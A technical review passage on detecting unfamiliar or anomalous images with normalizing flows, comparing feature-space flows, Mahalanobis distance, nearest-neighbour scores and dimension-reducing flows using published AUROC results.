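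Detecting AI-generated images is even harder for a flow trained only on familiar data. In *CLIP-Flow*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. When they trained anomaly detectors on natural photographs alone, the detectors generalized poorly to generated images. They suspect this is because natural photographs are too varied.

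So they made substitutes for generated images by taking natural photographs and randomly removing some of their Fourier frequencies. Their flow minimizes

$$-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{natural}}\log p(h)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{altered}}\log p(h)$$

where h is the feature vector after a linear layer has shortened it and the method has scaled it to length 1. This is close to the objective with which Kirichenko's group trained flows to separate two data sets. Accuracy on images from various generators was 87.3%, and it was still 84.9% with the second term alone, when the flow had only altered photographs to learn from.

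The success of that last version shows that the method has moved far from density estimation. Yuan and colleagues derive the second term by assuming that the altered images follow a density proportional to 1/p and that the normalizing constant doesn't depend on the flow. But the constant equals one over the integral of 1/p, so it does depend on the flow, and the derivation doesn't strictly hold. It makes more sense to regard the trained flow as a classifier with an invertible architecture.

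In one astronomy study, the choice of features determined which images were least likely under the flow. Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What's Real*, fitted flows to three embeddings of the same roughly 100,000 galaxy images and looked at the twelve least likely images under each. With features from AION-1, a large general model for astronomy, several of the twelve showed instrument faults such as saturated pixels and coloured bands. The outliers were similar with features from an encoder trained to represent the telescope's effects. With a third encoder, trained to represent only the galaxy, the outliers were merging and disturbed galaxies without such faults.

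The second and third encoders learned this division from pairs of images. One received the same galaxy from a different telescope, the other received different galaxies from the same telescope, and a decoder had to reconstruct the missing image from both encoders' outputs. The evidence is a few dozen pictures, with no measured detection rate, but the three sets clearly differ. The encoder determines whether a saturated pixel or a galactic merger counts as anomalous, because the flow can only detect what is rare in the features it receives.

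### What the features cost

A feature-space flow computes the exact density of a feature vector, not of the image, because many images can share the same features. Its values can't be converted to bits per dimension for the image. Likelihoods from two extractors aren't comparable either, because rescaling the features changes their density without improving the detector. The extractor also can't be trained on likelihood alone, because it could raise the likelihood indefinitely by shrinking all its outputs towards one point.

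Scaling every vector to length 1, as both the medical detector and CLIP-Flow do, removes that freedom but places the vectors on a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space in which the flow defines its density. As with manifold overfitting, the flow can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating its density more tightly around the sphere. This doesn't help detection, because the features of unfamiliar images lie on the same sphere.

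A flow trained on extracted features can't detect changes that the extractor ignores. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, measured this by adding blur, noise and other damage to photographs at five levels of severity. They averaged a ResNet's features over each image and trained flows on the averages. At the mildest level, all six flows scored between 0.496 and 0.499, no better than guessing. At the strongest level, a flow on features from the first three stages of the ResNet reached 0.736, while the same design on the last two stages reached 0.615. Networks that recognize objects learn to disregard changes that don't affect what the object is, which helps them classify but makes a failing camera harder to detect from their features.

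The extractor also brings in information that a pixel flow never had. EfficientNet learned from a very large set of labelled photographs that includes many animals and vehicles, so pixels and features aren't compared on equal data. Lotfi and colleagues train their organ classifier and their flow on the same 41,072 slices, but the classifier needs a label for each one. The galaxy encoder needs images of the same object from two telescopes. In each case, people have indirectly specified which differences matter.

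### Simpler scores on features

Once a good extractor has done most of the work, a flow may not be necessary. The usual alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which treats the features h of each class as Gaussian with its own mean μ_k and a shared covariance matrix Σ. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it, the score is the negative of

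$$\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

For a single class, the Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple linear flow. The map z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ) turns Gaussian features into a standard Gaussian, its volume term is the same for every input, and the squared distance is ‖z‖². A deeper flow can improve on this only where the features aren't Gaussian.

Suppose one feature forms two clusters, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both peaks at 0, where the true density is 45 times lower than at 3. A flow can model this gap, but the Mahalanobis distance can also detect it if class labels are available, because 0 is three standard deviations from either mean. The distance to the nearest stored training example also works, and it requires neither labels nor a flow.

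The table compares published AUROCs. ViM, in the last column, combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

| Task | Flow | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT against other medical images | 0.938 | 0.647 | – | 0.881 |
| Brain MRI against changed scans | 0.846 | 0.809 | – | 0.807 |
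| Defects in MVTec AD | 0.993 | – | 0.991 | – |
| Damaged photographs, middle severity | 0.588 | 0.703 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| Damaged photographs, strongest severity | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.789 | 0.752 |

The flow wins clearly in the first two rows, but some of its lead, including part of the 0.29 gap on CT slices, could come from how the features were prepared. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 image models and found that the Mahalanobis distance works erratically when the lengths of feature vectors vary a lot. Scaling the vectors to length 1 improved it consistently. The medical flow received scaled vectors from all five stages of the network, but it was compared with the original 2018 Mahalanobis method, which doesn't include that scaling.

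On industrial defects, flows compete with PatchCore, which stores features of normal patches in a memory bank and compares new patches with them. PatchCore's figure is inferred from PatchFlow's claim to have cut the error by 20%. The difference of 0.002 is small for the extra training, though a flow doesn't need to store a memory bank. PatchCore did better on some products, such as capsules (0.981 against 0.972), and worse on others, such as grids (0.982 against 0.998).

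On the photographs in the last two rows, the simpler scores did better than the flows, even though each row lists only the best of the six flows. This comparison is also uneven, because Becker and colleagues gave the flows averaged features from a ResNet and the other methods features from an object detector. They also write that every flow scored below 0.70 at the strongest severity, but their results list two above 0.73. The best result, 0.971, came from changing the features. They trained an embedding specifically to distinguish kinds of image damage, then used the plain cosine distance from an average clean image as the score.

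### Flows that reduce the dimension themselves

A flow can also learn a smaller set of dimensions from the data, without a separate feature extractor. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) proposes this to avoid the full-size latent space and restricted layers of ordinary flows. An injective flow maps d latent numbers to D pixel values, with d smaller than D, so its outputs form a d-dimensional surface in pixel space. It is also called a "rectangular flow" because its Jacobian J has D rows and d columns.

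A rectangular matrix has no determinant, so the density along the surface is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J)$$

This volume term takes more computation than a coupling flow's, because adding up the layers' log-determinants doesn't give the right volume change on a surface. For example, a layer that doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second alone has a determinant of 2, but it stretches a line along the first coordinate by a factor of 2 and a line along the second by a factor of 1. The stretching depends on which way the surface runs, so the program has to calculate the volume change for the whole chain of layers together. With 512 latent numbers, computing J exactly takes 512 passes of differentiation for each image, and forming JᵀJ for a 3,072-dimensional image takes another 800 million multiplications. Faster methods estimate the volume term or its gradient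 from random vectors.

The formula also applies only to points on the surface, and an unfamiliar image will usually lie off it. In the two-pixel example, let the surface be the line x₁ = x₂. The closest point to the pair (0.2, 0.8) is (0.5, 0.5), so both pairs get the same latent value and density. They differ in their reconstruction error, the squared distance from the input to its closest point on the surface, which is 0.18 for the first pair and zero for the second.

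A detector has to combine this error with the density. One way is to assume Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the surface, which subtracts the error divided by 2σ² from the log-density. The pair (0.2, 0.8) loses 2.25 nats with σ = 0.2 and 36 with σ = 0.05. The user has to choose or fit σ, and a small value makes the detector depend almost entirely on reconstruction. Smooth unfamiliar images may well be easy to reconstruct, so the detector could again favor simple images.

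*Flowification* (2022) takes a different approach and lets a layer drop some coordinates, while a second network models the dropped values given the ones that remain:

$$p(\text{kept},\text{dropped})=p(\text{kept})\;p(\text{dropped}\mid\text{kept})$$

If the second factor doesn't depend on the kept coordinates, the arrangement is the same as the early exits in RealNVP and Glow, and fine detail can still dominate the likelihood.

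FloDR, a method for drawing two-dimensional maps of large data sets, keeps the discarded part explicitly. Baraka and Probst (2026), in *FloDR*, run the data through four coupling layers and use the first two output coordinates y as the position on the map. The other D − 2 coordinates form a residual r. For a 28-by-28 image of a digit, that leaves 782 numbers in the residual. The map and residual together determine the input exactly, and the density is

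$$\log p(x)=\log p(y)+\log p(r\mid y)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

By default, FloDR's training shapes only the map y, keeping neighbours close and large distances in the right order. FloDR then freezes the flow and fits a mixture of Gaussians to y and a Gaussian to the residual r given y. It can return the log density of any point, so it could be used as a detector, although its designers evaluated it as a way of visualizing data. The full density would probably share the weakness of other full-dimensional flows, since nearly all its terms come from r. The density of y alone would miss any anomaly that changes only r.

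The length of the residual r wouldn't be a safe substitute. Baraka and Probst point out that one can re-encode r differently at each map position without moving any point on the map, so they exclude both its length and the volume term from their diagnostics. Le Lan and Dinh distrust density thresholds for much the same reason.

One of the remaining diagnostics measures what is lost by reducing the data to two dimensions. It compares a classifier that predicts a label, such as cell type, from the map y with one that predicts it from both y and the residual r. The average difference between their log-probabilities estimates how much information about the label is in r but missing from y. In single-cell datasets, the difference was 0.12 nats for human bone marrow, 0.19 for mouse cerebellum and 0.72, or about one bit per cell, for plant seeds. This check requires labelled examples of the distinction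 in question, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't have.
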